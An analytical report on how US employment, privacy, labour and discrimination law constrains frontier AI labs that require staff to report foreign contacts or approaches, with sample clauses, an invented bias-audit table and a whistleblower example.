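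Download limits can't stop employees from sharing what they remember. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell his team about an internal Google library, and asked whether confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the documents were subject to them "but knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. File logs also wouldn't have captured what a hidden recorder picked up in OpenAI's conference room. Staff found that recorder themselves.

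A lab would therefore gain more from restricting who can copy its model weights than from requiring those people to report their contacts. To protect research methods that can be explained in a conversation, the lab depends on an employee reporting that someone asked about them. It is most likely to get such a report when the same person has approached several employees.

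## What a US employer may ask and how it can enforce the answer

A private employer in the United States can generally ask its staff about foreign contacts, and it can dismiss someone who lies or refuses to answer. No single statute governs such questions. The limits come from labour, privacy and discrimination law and from rules about life outside work, and legislators mostly wrote them with ordinary jobs in mind. California's laws matter most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there.

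### Sanctions without a clearance

A lab's quickest sanction is to remove access. It controls its own systems, so it can take an engineer off a project on suspicion and investigate afterwards, as Google did when it suspended Linwei Ding's access within an hour. Dismissal adds limited security because the employee leaves with everything she remembers. For smaller breaches, a lab can give a written warning, cut a bonus or withhold a promotion.

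Dismissal is legally easy in most cases. California law presumes that a job with no fixed term is at will, so a researcher fired for honestly forgetting a contact couldn't sue merely because the penalty was harsh. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause to dismiss someone after a probationary period.

Many lab employees would mind losing their equity more than losing their salary. If a researcher receives $4 million in shares that vest in equal monthly instalments over four years, and the lab dismisses her after 18 months, she keeps $1.5 million and loses $2.5 million, assuming the share price hasn't changed. California's Supreme Court held in 2009 that an employer may let unvested shares lapse when an employee leaves early, because the employee hasn't yet earned them. Taking back vested shares is much riskier for the company, since state law protects pay already earned.

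Threatening to cancel unvested equity is the closest a lab can come to threatening to revoke a security clearance. The threat is weaker because a rival can replace the lost equity with a new grant, while no other employer can restore a clearance. A large penalty also discourages late reports, since an employee who could lose $2.5 million has a strong reason never to admit that a report is overdue.

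One of the two main exceptions to at-will employment is the public policy exception, which California recognises and New York's courts largely don't. Under it, an employer can't dismiss someone for refusing to break the law or for exercising a right that serves the public. That can include the right to privacy. A California appeal court decided in 1990 that a worker fired for refusing a drug test could sue on that basis, so an employee fired for refusing to list her friends might try the same argument.

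The exception doesn't necessarily protect an employee who tells her company something useful. Daniel Foley alleged that his employer fired him after he warned it that the FBI was investigating his new supervisor for embezzling from a previous company. In 1988 California's Supreme Court rejected his public policy claim because the warning served only the employer's private interest, but it let him pursue a claim that the company had broken an implied promise to fire people only for good cause.

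The contract exception is based on such promises. Courts may find one in a handbook, a manager's assurances or the way a company has treated people over many years. In 1984 a California appeals court upheld a $300,000 award to Virginia Rulon-Miller, a manager IBM had dismissed for dating a man who worked for a competitor. IBM had told staff in its policies that their private lives were their own business unless their work suffered.

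A lab that promises leniency for late reports may therefore be legally bound by that promise. Company lawyers usually try to prevent this by stating that nothing in the policy changes at-will employment. That disclaimer protects the lab in court, but an employee deciding whether to admit a mistake may notice that the promise isn't binding.

### Checking the answers

The government can compare a clearance holder's answers with intelligence files, travel records and interviews with people who know her, and some agencies use polygraphs. A lab can check an employee's answers against its own logs, public sources and whatever a private investigator can lawfully find.

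The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or suggesting a lie detector test, and from punishing anyone who refuses one. An employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage, may request a polygraph if the employee had access to the property and the employer reasonably suspects her of involvement. It must first explain the suspicion to her in writing. Even then, it can't dismiss her over the result, or over a refusal, without other evidence.

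A lab that discovered somebody had copied its model weights might meet these conditions for a few people, but it couldn't test everyone once a year on whether they had reported all their foreign contacts. California also bars employers from making a polygraph a condition of keeping a job, and lets them request one only after telling the employee in writing that she may decline. The federal act lets the government itself test some contractors' staff on defence and intelligence work, but that doesn't extend to a lab's commercial research.

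Labs probably lose little from the polygraph ban. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. It calculated that if the polygraph were set to catch eight of the spies, nearly 1,600 innocent people would also fail.

Limits on access to private accounts could be a bigger obstacle to enforcement. California employers may not require or request that employees hand over personal social media, which the state's Labor Code defines to include private emails and text messages. They may still ask for material they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. New York has had a similar law since 2024.

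Most suspicious approaches to lab staff arrive as messages, often on LinkedIn, and a security team would want to see them. A rule that required employees to forward the messages could conflict with the California statute, since receiving an odd message isn't misconduct. A safer rule would require only a description of the approach and let the employee decide whether to attach the message. If she gives a false description, the lab may have grounds to investigate and could then ask for the original.

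### Workers acting together

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. A workplace rule can violate the act even if it doesn't mention unions and nobody has been punished under it. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the act, set the current test for such rules in a 2023 decision called *Stericycle*. NLRB's *Board Adopts New Standard for Assessing Lawfulness of Work Rules* describes two steps:

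1. The board's general counsel, who acts as the prosecutor, must prove that the rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using their rights. If she does, the board presumes the rule is unlawful.
2. The employer can still win if it proves that a "legitimate and substantial" business need lies behind the rule and that a narrower version wouldn't meet that need.

The board reads the rule the way a reasonable employee who depends on the company for her living would. The employer's good intentions alone don't make the rule lawful.

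*Stericycle* still appears to be the test in early December 2026, but it may not last. In August the Senate confirmed a new board member, which gave Republicans a 3–1 majority, and by custom the board needs three votes to overturn a precedent. The law firm Taft predicts in *A New NLRB Majority* that the board will reverse several Biden-era precedents, case by case, over 12 to 24 months. Carey (2026), the board's general counsel, disclosed in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* that she is asking the board to discard *Stericycle* in a case against Honeywell, though she told regional offices to keep applying existing law.

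Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reported that the NLRB's new majority overturned a precedent for the first time on 23 September. That decision dealt with abusive conduct during protected activity and did not change the test for workplace rules.

The Honeywell case is close to what a lab would face. An administrative law judge found the company's broad confidentiality policy unlawful even though it didn't expressly forbid talk about working conditions, according to NT Lakis' *NLRB Judge Flags Broad Confidentiality Policy as Unlawful*. Carey's office prosecuted Honeywell under the test she now wants the board to abandon. Such cases can move slowly. According to Judge Key's decision in *Honeywell International, Inc*, an employee filed the charge in October 2023, the board's regional office issued a complaint in July 2025, and the hearing took place that December.

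A contact-reporting duty raises this problem when it covers conversations that the act protects, which include discussions of working conditions with outsiders as well as with coworkers. If a lab requires staff to report anyone who asks for "confidential information", an employee might think she has to report a friend at another lab who asks what she earns, a journalist who asks about 80-hour weeks, and a union organiser who asks for a list of her team. The lab would learn who was organising, and staff who foresaw that might avoid such conversations.

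Preventing espionage is a legitimate and substantial interest, so the dispute would be about whether a narrower rule could serve it. A lab can easily write a narrower rule by naming the information it wants to protect, which makes a vague rule hard to justify.

The short conduct-based rule proposed earlier also needs changing, because it requires a report when someone "asks you to hide a contact from us", and union organisers commonly advise workers to keep early meetings from management. An exception for talk about pay, working conditions and organising would fix this and make the rule more likely to pass whichever test the board adopts. Taft thinks the board will choose a less stringent standard than *Stericycle*, but is unsure whether it will return to the 2017 standard, under which some kinds of rule were always lawful.

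If a lab loses such a case, the board can order it to withdraw the rule and to reinstate anyone it dismissed for protected activity, with back pay. The board can't fine the lab.

The National Labor Relations Act doesn't protect supervisors. Congressional Research Service's *The Definition of “Supervisor” Under the National Labor Relations Act* (2012) explains that a supervisor is anyone with authority to perform any one of 12 functions, if using that authority takes independent judgement. The functions, which FindLaw's *NLRB Clarifies Definition Of Supervisor* quotes in full, include hiring, promoting, disciplining and assigning other employees. Making recommendations on these matters that the company effectively follows also counts.

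Job titles don't determine who is a supervisor, and at AI labs people with very different responsibilities may all be a "member of technical staff". A research lead whose ratings determine her team's promotions is probably a supervisor, but an engineer who suggests experiments that colleagues are free to ignore is not. Courts also deny the act's protection to managers who make company policy. A lab could therefore impose a broader reporting duty on its executives without breaching the act, but most of the researchers and engineers in a tiered scheme would still be protected.

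### California's right to privacy

In 1972, California's voters added a right to privacy to the state constitution. In *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994), the state's Supreme Court held that the right binds private organisations as well as the government. The case concerned drug tests for student athletes, which the court allowed.

An employee who sues under *Hill* has to show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances, and a serious invasion of that privacy. The employer can respond that its own interests justify the invasion. The employee can then point to an effective alternative that would intrude less.

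Close friendships and family relationships are fairly clearly private, so most disputes would be about the other steps. Employees who joined before the rule existed have a better argument than recruits who read it before signing, because advance notice weakens the expectation of privacy. How serious the invasion is depends on the questions, who can read the answers and how long the lab keeps them. "Do you receive money from a foreign government?" is much less intrusive than "List your foreign friends and describe each relationship."

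A rule for all staff is weakest when compared with narrower alternatives. An accountant with no access to research might argue that the lab could have limited the rule to people who can copy the weights, or to contacts who ask for secrets. The lab would need evidence that these narrower rules fail, and no study appears to have compared them with a rule for all staff. The lab would have a stronger case for questioning someone who can copy an unreleased model.

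The *Hill* court also wrote that an obvious invasion of certain fundamental freedoms, including the freedom to pursue consensual family relationships, requires a compelling interest. A lab that forbade its staff to marry foreigners would have to meet that standard. A duty to report a marriage is less drastic, and it isn't clear which standard a court would apply to it.

The closest precedent involving scientists comes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs. In 2007, 28 employees there sued over new government background checks that included questions about drug treatment and open-ended questions for their references. None held a job the government considered sensitive. The US Supreme Court upheld the checks in 2011 without dissent. It assumed for the sake of argument that the federal constitution protects this kind of privacy, and found the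 questions reasonable for an employer, partly because a federal law limited what the government could do with the answers.

A lab could find some support in that decision, but the court was applying federal law to the government. California's privacy right is more explicit, and the answers employees give a private company don't have the same statutory protection. A lab that wanted to rely on the court's reasoning would be wise to set its own strict limits on who may see the reports.

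### Politics and life outside work

California forbids employers to adopt a rule that prevents staff from taking part in politics or tends to control their political activities or affiliations. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court held that "politics" covers campaigning for a cause, such as gay rights, as well as for a candidate.

This matters for a lab that copies SEAD 3's requirement to report voting in a foreign election. A private employer that asked about voting could expect a complaint that it was discouraging staff from voting, especially if someone lost a project after answering. Many diaspora groups are political, and an engineer might leave an organisation that campaigns for Tibet or Hong Kong if she had to report its members to her employer. Courts have had little reason to decide how far the statute covers foreign politics. A lab can avoid the issue by requiring staff to report payments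 and official positions, but not votes or memberships.

California's general protection for employees' private lives is limited. The state's Labor Code lets employees claim lost wages if an employer punishes them for lawful conduct outside working hours and away from the premises, but appeal courts have read this as only a way to enforce rights that exist elsewhere in the law. An employee disciplined for not reporting a friendship would therefore still have to show that the employer violated another right, such as the constitutional right to privacy.

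New York has a more specific statute, which would apply to staff in a lab's New York office. Under section 201-d of its Labor Law, an employer can't dismiss people for certain lawful activities in their own time and off its premises:

- running for office, campaigning for a candidate, or raising money for a party or political group;
- unpaid recreation, such as sports, games, hobbies and reading;
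- belonging to a union.

The statute doesn't list friendship or romance. In 1995 a New York appeals court ruled that Walmart hadn't violated it by firing two employees for dating, because dating wasn't a recreational activity. Courts have mostly followed that reading since.

An employee who plays chess every week with a foreign diplomat has a better claim to protection because games are on the statute's list. But if she hid the games and the lab dismissed her, the lab would argue that it had punished her for hiding them. The statute does not protect activities that create a material conflict of interest with the employer's trade secrets or other proprietary information. That exception would probably cover games with a friend who works for a competing lab and discusses research while playing, but not games with every foreign friend.

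### An employee's rights over the file

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has applied fully to employee data since January 2023. It covers any large company doing business in the state, including the frontier labs. When a lab collects a contact report, it must tell the employee what information it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep that information. It may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to that purpose.

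Citizenship, immigration status and ethnic origin count as sensitive information under the act, and a lab that requires employees to report foreign contacts will almost inevitably collect at least one of them. Since January 2026, regulations have required companies to assess the privacy risks before they start most processing of sensitive information, with exceptions for routine matters such as payroll. A lab that introduced a reporting duty now would probably have to do such an assessment. A good assessment would require the lab to explain in writing why it needs each item on the form.

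Employees can also ask to see the data the lab holds about them, correct it or have it deleted, and the lab normally has 45 days to respond. It can refuse to delete information that it reasonably needs for security, such as a record of a researcher's contact with a front company. Requests to see the file are harder for a security team to handle, because the file might include a colleague's report about the researcher. The act protects other people's rights, but removing the colleague's name may not be enough to hide who wrote the report.

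Friends whom employees name in their reports also have rights if they live in California. An Iranian graduate student at Stanford could ask a lab what it had recorded about her, even if she had never worked for it. Few would ask, because most would not know that a friend had reported them.

Employees generally can't sue over a refused request, because the state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce these parts of the CCPA. The act is therefore only a modest deterrent to a single unfair decision. But it gives labs a reason to collect less, since nobody can demand to see or steal information that a lab never recorded.

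### The background-check act

Lyons wants Congress to override a California background-check law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. It applies when an employer pays an outside firm for a report on someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. The employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get her written permission and let her request a copy of the report.

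Lyons worries about giving candidates a copy of the report. He told the committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A report might reveal which front companies the investigators know about, or who told them about a candidate's second job. A candidate working for a foreign service could pass this to her handler. But an honest candidate has an equally good reason to want the copy. Investigators may have confused her with someone who has the same common name, and she can't correct that mistake without seeing the report.

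Companies may commission such checks if they notify the employee and get permission, so Lyons goes too far when he says that the act "prevents" them. The act drops both requirements when an employer orders a report because it suspects the employee of wrongdoing. A lab that had heard about an employee's secret company in Beijing could therefore hire an investigator without telling him first. Lyons's complaint applies mainly to routine screening of people who are not under suspicion.

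The act also has little to do with contact reporting itself, and no part of it stops a lab from asking an employee directly about her contacts. Its rules on reports compiled by outside agencies don't apply when she fills in her lab's form or tells its security team about a strange message. They could apply if the lab then paid a firm to investigate her further. If the lab's own staff look her up in public records, a separate provision generally entitles her to copies of what they find.

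Lyons proposes federally authorised checks for "foreign ownership, control, or influence", a term that government contracting rules normally apply to companies, not people. Just Security's plan for vetting foreign AI staff includes a more limited override of state law. Congress would override only the procedural requirements in a state's protections, and only for defined sensitive roles at AI companies.

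Neither proposal would fully solve Lyons's problem if it removed only state rules. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires an employer to get someone's permission for a routine report from an outside firm, and to give her a copy before rejecting or dismissing her because of it. Unless Congress amended that act too, a lab would still have to show a candidate the assessment before turning her down.

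Just Security also suggests a way to avoid the conflict without new legislation. If the government helps with vetting, as Trump's June memorandum allows, it could keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation about access. This would protect intelligence sources better than a private report. But employees could lose a project because of a recommendation that neither they nor their managers could examine. A fair scheme would let them appeal, as clearance holders can.

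### Two sample clauses

Suppose a lab in San Francisco is choosing between two clauses, "Employees must report every friend who is a foreign national" and "Employees must report any request for confidential information." Either would apply to all staff, with dismissal as the maximum penalty.

The clause about friends is harder to defend. It is most vulnerable under the California constitution, because it asks for private facts about people who may have shown no interest in the lab, and a narrower question could protect the lab. The CCPA's proportionality requirement also weighs against the clause, and the lab would be recording the citizenship of hundreds or thousands of outsiders. Labour law could be a problem too, because colleagues who are friends often discuss pay, and the clause would make staff list their friendships with foreign co-workers. New York's off-duty law would add little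 to the case against the clause, and the background-check act wouldn't apply. Discrimination law poses a separate and serious risk, because the burden would fall mostly on immigrants.

A court might still uphold the clause. At-will employment would let the lab dismiss most people who broke it, and an employee would have to bring a costly lawsuit to find out whether the constitution protected her. The clause would be more likely to survive if the lab limited it to people who can copy the weights, told staff about it before they took the job, and replaced "friend" with "close and continuing relationship". "Friend" is also hard to enforce, because a lab that dismissed someone for failing to list a tennis partner would have to explain why the partner counted as a friend.

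The clause about confidential information asks little about anyone's private life, so privacy law is no great obstacle. It applies to a request from an American as much as to one from a foreigner. Its weakness is the vague phrase that also caused trouble for Honeywell, because staff may reasonably think it includes their pay and working conditions. The lab can fix this with a few more words:

> Report any request from outside the company for unpublished research, source code, model weights, security details or product plans that you are not authorised to share. You do not have to report questions about pay, hours, working conditions or forming a union.

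Under *Stericycle*, the lab could defend this version by pointing to the specific secrets the rule names. Whistleblower law would require another exception, for employees who contact regulators or other authorities. The lab should also let staff describe a private message instead of forwarding it. An employee who didn't realise that a question was improper could still break the rule, and at-will employment would allow the lab to dismiss her for it, though it could choose not to. Staff will judge the rule by how the lab treats the first person who reports late.

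## Discrimination by national origin and citizenship

A reporting rule worded the same for everyone can still discriminate in two ways. Managers may enforce it more harshly against some groups, which US lawyers call disparate treatment. Even if managers enforce it evenly, it may burden some groups more because their families and friends live abroad, which US lawyers call disparate impact.

Suppose a lab requires its engineers to report every close relationship with a foreign national. Claire, who grew up in Ohio, has three to report. Lin, who grew up in Hangzhou and became a US citizen ten years ago, has sixty, including relatives and friends from school. If each report takes ten minutes, Claire spends half an hour on hers and Lin spends ten hours. If each has a 2% chance of overlooking any one relationship, Claire has about a 6% chance of leaving out at least one, and Lin has about a 70%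 chance. Although Lin is just as honest and careful, a lab that dismisses people for omissions is far more likely to dismiss her than Claire.

That is disparate impact. If the security team also accepted Claire's list without comment but called Lin in to explain hers because she was born in China, that would be disparate treatment.

A rule based on conduct would narrow the gap between Lin and Claire, since neither would have to report a friend who asked for nothing. It might not close the gap, because Lin may still get more invitations from Chinese institutes. Recruiters look for people who speak the language and have family nearby.

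### Title VII

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. National origin means the country that a person or her ancestors came from, so the law protects Lin although she is a US citizen. The list doesn't include citizenship, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that Title VII allows employers to refuse to hire non-citizens, unless the refusal has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. A rule that singled out citizens of one country would be much riskier for a lab than one that covered all non-citizens, because a court could easily see the single-country rule as a rule about national origin.

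To prove disparate treatment, an employee has to show that the lab treated her worse because of where she or her family came from, usually by pointing to a colleague who did the same thing and was treated better. She doesn't need to have lost her job or any pay. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer must show some harm, but that the harm need not be significant. So Lin might have a claim if the lab took her off a project after she reported a call from Hangzhou, but left Claire on hers after a similar call from Toronto.

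Disparate-impact claims don't require proof of a motive. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out the three steps in the statute:

1. The employee shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
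3. The employee can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Lin could probably get past step 1 if the lab had dismissed people or removed them from projects for incomplete lists, and most of those people were immigrants. The lab would answer that espionage is a real threat, and Lin would propose the conduct-based rule as the alternative.

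The same opinion would make Lin's case much harder. It concludes that an employer needs only a rational business purpose, and that courts should presume requirements such as background checks to be job-related. An employee would also need specific evidence that her alternative works equally well. No published study compares a rule about friendships with one about conduct, so under this reading Lin would lose for lack of evidence.

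The opinion binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Courts do not have to follow it. Zheliabovskii (2026) noted in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that private plaintiffs can still sue for disparate impact.

They will get little help from the EEOC, though. Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House education committee, complained in a letter that the commission had decided to stop enforcing the ban on disparate impact. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission sent the White House a proposal in October 2026 to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on the subject. An employee must file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but she can still sue if the commission declines to act.

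None of this protects a lab that intentionally treats people differently. The EEOC has made national origin discrimination a priority, although its main concern is bias against American workers. McCants-Goldman (2025), in *EEOC Publishes Guidance on Discrimination Against American Nationals in Employment*, quotes the commission's statement that Title VII's protections "apply equally to all racial, ethnic, and national origin groups".

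### The national-security exception

Title VII's national-security exception probably doesn't cover a frontier AI lab. The exception allows an employer to refuse to hire, or to dismiss, someone who hasn't met a national-security requirement for the job or the premises, but only if the requirement comes from a security programme under a federal statute or an executive order.

A lab's own reporting rule comes from neither source. Following a voluntary standard like SL5 doesn't change that, and neither does the government's offer to help "willing" companies with vetting, because a company can decline it. The exception would apply to a lab employee whose classified contract work requires a clearance that the government has revoked, but not to her colleagues doing the lab's commercial research.

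Congress could change this by requiring labs to vet staff in certain posts. Even then, the exception covers only hiring, dismissal and job referrals. A lab that met the conditions could dismiss someone who failed the government's requirement, but the exception would not permit the lab to pay her less or let colleagues harass her because of her origins.

### Citizenship, and the people the statute leaves out

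A separate immigration statute, the U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, bans employers with more than three employees from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or dismiss a "protected individual". The term covers US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum, and most people who recently became permanent residents.

The definition leaves out much of a frontier lab's foreign workforce. It excludes researchers on H-1B or student visas, as well as permanent residents who don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. Permanent residents usually become eligible after five years, so a researcher who has held a green card for eight years and never applied has no claim under this statute, even though export law treats her like a citizen.

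Visa holders are therefore in the worst position if a lab dismisses them for breaking a rule that applies only to non-citizens, although they can still sue if the lab discriminated by national origin. Section 1981, a Reconstruction-era civil rights law, may also help them, since several federal courts have read it to bar private employers from discriminating against non-citizens.

The immigration statute also doesn't cover working conditions, so a lab that required only its permanent residents to report contacts might not violate it until the lab dismissed one of them for failing to comply. The statute has an exception for distinctions that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires, but a company's own worry about espionage doesn't qualify.

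### California's own law

Most frontier lab staff in California have stronger protection under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act. It covers employers with five or more staff and bans discrimination by race, ancestry and national origin. State regulations define national origin to include marriage to or association with people from a national-origin group. Claire could therefore complain if the lab took her off a project because her husband was born in Iran.

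The regulations also allow disparate-impact claims, on terms much less favorable to employers than the Justice Department's. The employer has to prove that the practice is necessary to the safe and efficient operation of the business and that it effectively serves its purpose. A lab that required lists of foreign friends would have to explain how those lists had helped to prevent theft, and there is little evidence it could use. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of federal law, Lin would have to prove that a narrower rule works as well. California would first require the lab to prove that its broad rule is effective.

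California has a security exception too, but only for "applicable security regulations" that the federal or state government has established. The state's regulations also bar discrimination by immigration status, unless the employer shows by clear and convincing evidence that federal immigration law requires it. This protects visa holders whom the federal statute omits. Damages can also be higher in California, because Title VII caps compensatory and punitive damages at $300,000 for the largest employers and the California act has no cap.

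### Employers who over-read export rules

Companies have got into trouble for using security rules to justify extra demands on foreign staff. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Agreement with General Motors and Announces a New Resource* describes a 2023 settlement over how General Motors checked whether new employees could see export-controlled technology. Until at least September 2021, the company required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. It didn't need the passport, because export law lets permanent residents, like citizens, see controlled technology without a licence.

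From July 2019 to May 2021, General Motors also combined this check with the process for verifying that new employees may work in the United States, and as a result demanded unnecessary documents from non-citizens. It agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties, separate the two processes, train its staff and accept monitoring. The company said it made "no admission of wrongdoing", according to Firstpost's *US, General Motors settle immigration based discrimination claims against non-US citizens*.

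The sum is small for a carmaker or a frontier lab, but a lab could easily repeat the mistake. SEAD 3 requires clearance holders to report foreign passports. A lab that copied this rule and then required only its permanent residents to show their passports before starting work would be doing much the same as General Motors did.

In 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice also sued SpaceX, alleging that it had wrongly cited export rules to turn away refugees and people granted asylum. SpaceX denied this, and the department dropped the case in 2025. The department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) advises employers not to limit jobs to citizens just because the work involves export-controlled items, since the export rules contain no hiring requirements.

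### When the law requires a distinction

Export rules do require companies to distinguish between employees when they share controlled technology. Releasing it inside the United States to an employee who isn't a U.S. citizen, permanent resident, refugee or asylee counts as a "deemed export" to her country. For dual-use technology, which has both civil and military uses, the Commerce Department determines that country by her most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it would treat a Chinese-born engineer who later became Canadian as Canadian.

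If a lab needs a licence to share controlled information with a foreign employee, it has to apply for each employee separately and keep them away from the controlled work while it waits. According to Just Security, nationals of some partner countries qualify for exceptions, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. For military technical data, the State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. A lab may therefore have to keep a Chinese researcher out of tests designed to make a model produce weapons-related information, regardless of her friendships or conduct.

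A lab that follows these rules makes a distinction the law requires. But the rules cover what an employee may see, and don't require her to report people who ask about it. A lab couldn't rely on them to justify requiring only its foreign staff to report consulting offers.

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to suspend Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide, went much further than the usual deemed-export rules. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The department had often sent such letters to chipmakers about particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter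 gave no specific details of the national-security concern. The company understood that the concern was a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, a problem unrelated to the foreign employees who lost access.

The order's legal basis was disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department's published opinions since 2009 had also held that using software remotely was not an export if the user did not receive the underlying technology. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

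On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but it didn't mention Fable 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Foreign staff therefore went without two of their employer's most advanced models, Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 apparently for 18 days.

During that time, an American secretly paid by a foreign state would have kept the access that a British engineer with no suspicious contacts would have lost. The order based access on citizenship because export law does, but a lab that wants to protect its secrets from recruiters has no reason to use the same criterion.

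Just Security cites a report by The Information that the administration had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but left the idea out of its June executive order after the industry objected. The exception for legally required distinctions wouldn't protect a lab that moved foreign staff off its best models before an order required it.

### Where bias can return

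Supporters of a duty based on access and conduct think it avoids most of these problems. If everyone who can copy the weights must report requests for secrets, offers of unexplained money and threats, neither who must report nor what they must report depends on anyone's birthplace. Just Security similarly argues that agencies vetting foreign staff should judge them by their "contacts and conduct." A reporting rule of this kind would be fairly easy to defend under both federal and California law, because it closely matches the risk and it is hard to think of a narrower rule that would work as well.

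Critics reply that the wording determines only who has to file a report. A security officer then decides whether to thank the employee, interview her, search her laptop or take away her access. If Claire and Lin both forward the same message from an unknown consulting firm, the officer might see Claire as a target and Lin as a possible accomplice, and open a file only on Lin. The China Initiative led to similar complaints about prosecutors.

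I have found no published study that measures this kind of bias in corporate security teams, so its size is unknown.

Even rare resentment of such treatment would matter, because if an officer opens a file on Lin for forwarding a message, Lin's colleagues will learn not to forward the messages they receive.

A security team can sensibly judge an approach by its source, but not by the origins of the employee who reports it. It can reasonably treat an offer from an institute tied to the Chinese military as more serious than one from a Canadian bank, but it can't lawfully treat either offer as more serious because the employee who forwarded it was born in China.

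Family pressure is harder to handle because employees with parents in China face a real risk. But nearly all of these employees would be of Chinese origin, so if a lab restricted access for all of them, a court might conclude that it was using their parents' address as a stand-in for national origin. The lab would lower its legal risk by telling all staff how this pressure works, offering help to anyone subjected to it, and restricting access only after a threat or request.

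Political pressure could make bias worse. Axios reported that the senators who wrote to AI companies in April wanted to know how the number of Chinese nationals with access to weights had changed over time. A company can lawfully count them, but it would risk a lawsuit if it moved Chinese researchers to other projects to report a smaller number.

### Safeguards that outsiders can check

A promise to be fair is hard to verify, but a lab can keep records that would reveal unequal treatment. The most useful comparison is how often the security team investigates people from different groups. The lab should work out the rate both per report and per employee, because the two can give very different answers. In this invented example, the team investigates 2% of all reports:

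| | Foreign-born staff | US-born staff |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Reports a year | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Investigations | 120 | 60 |
| Investigations per 100 reports | 2 | 2 |
| Investigations per 100 employees | 12 | 2 |

The equal rates per report suggest that officers treat similar reports alike. But a foreign-born employee is still six times as likely to face an investigation, because the rule requires her to file more reports. A narrower rule would change that, but better training for the officers wouldn't. If the team had investigated 240 of the foreign-born staff's reports, their rate per report would be twice as high, and the lab would need to find out whether those reports were more serious.

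The lab would have to collect data on national origin itself, because the demographic reports that the EEOC requires from employers cover race and sex, not national origin. The EEOC also voted in July 2026 to propose ending that requirement, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Staff could volunteer their country of birth to an outside auditor, who would give the lab only the totals. The security team shouldn't hold the data, since it would then have a list of employees by birthplace.

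A small number of investigations limits what such a comparison can prove. Suppose a tiered scheme leads to eight investigations in a year, six of them into Chinese-born staff, although Chinese-born staff filed only half the reports. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 29% of the time. The auditor would need several years of data, or data from several labs, to distinguish bias from chance.

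Other safeguards work even when there are few cases:

- Before opening an investigation, an officer writes down the conduct that justifies it, and a second reviewer approves it without seeing the employee's name or birthplace.
- The auditor gives officers matched practice cases that differ only in the employee's name and origin, and compares their decisions.
- The lab counts lost projects and withdrawn access as well as dismissals, since an employee can suffer real harm without losing her job.
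- Export-compliance staff keep citizenship documents separate from contact reports, and ask for them only where a job involves controlled technology.
- An employee who loses access gets the reasons in writing and can appeal to someone outside the security team.

Matched cases have worked well in research on hiring. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés and found that those with white-sounding names got about 50% more calls than similar ones with Black-sounding names. Security officers who know they are doing an exercise may be more careful than usual, so the auditor should slip some of the cases into their ordinary work.

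## Reporting duties and whistleblowers

A contact-reporting rule can also discourage employees from warning outsiders about a danger, even if the lab enforces the rule evenly. Suppose Nora, a US citizen, tests models for biological risks at a lab in San Francisco. Her team finds that a new model gives beginners real help in making a dangerous virus, but the lab's published safety report says it doesn't. Her manager refuses to correct the report, so Nora describes the problem to an official at the European AI Office in Brussels, a journalist at a London newspaper, and a safety researcher in Montreal. She also asks the researcher whether the result is as bad as it looks.

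The AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against model developers, so it's a sensible place for whistleblowers to go. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

If the lab requires staff to report every foreign contact, Nora has to name all three people. Anyone who reads those names next to her job title can guess what she has done. If she leaves them out, the lab can fire her for concealing foreign contacts, without mentioning the virus, and she loses her unvested shares.

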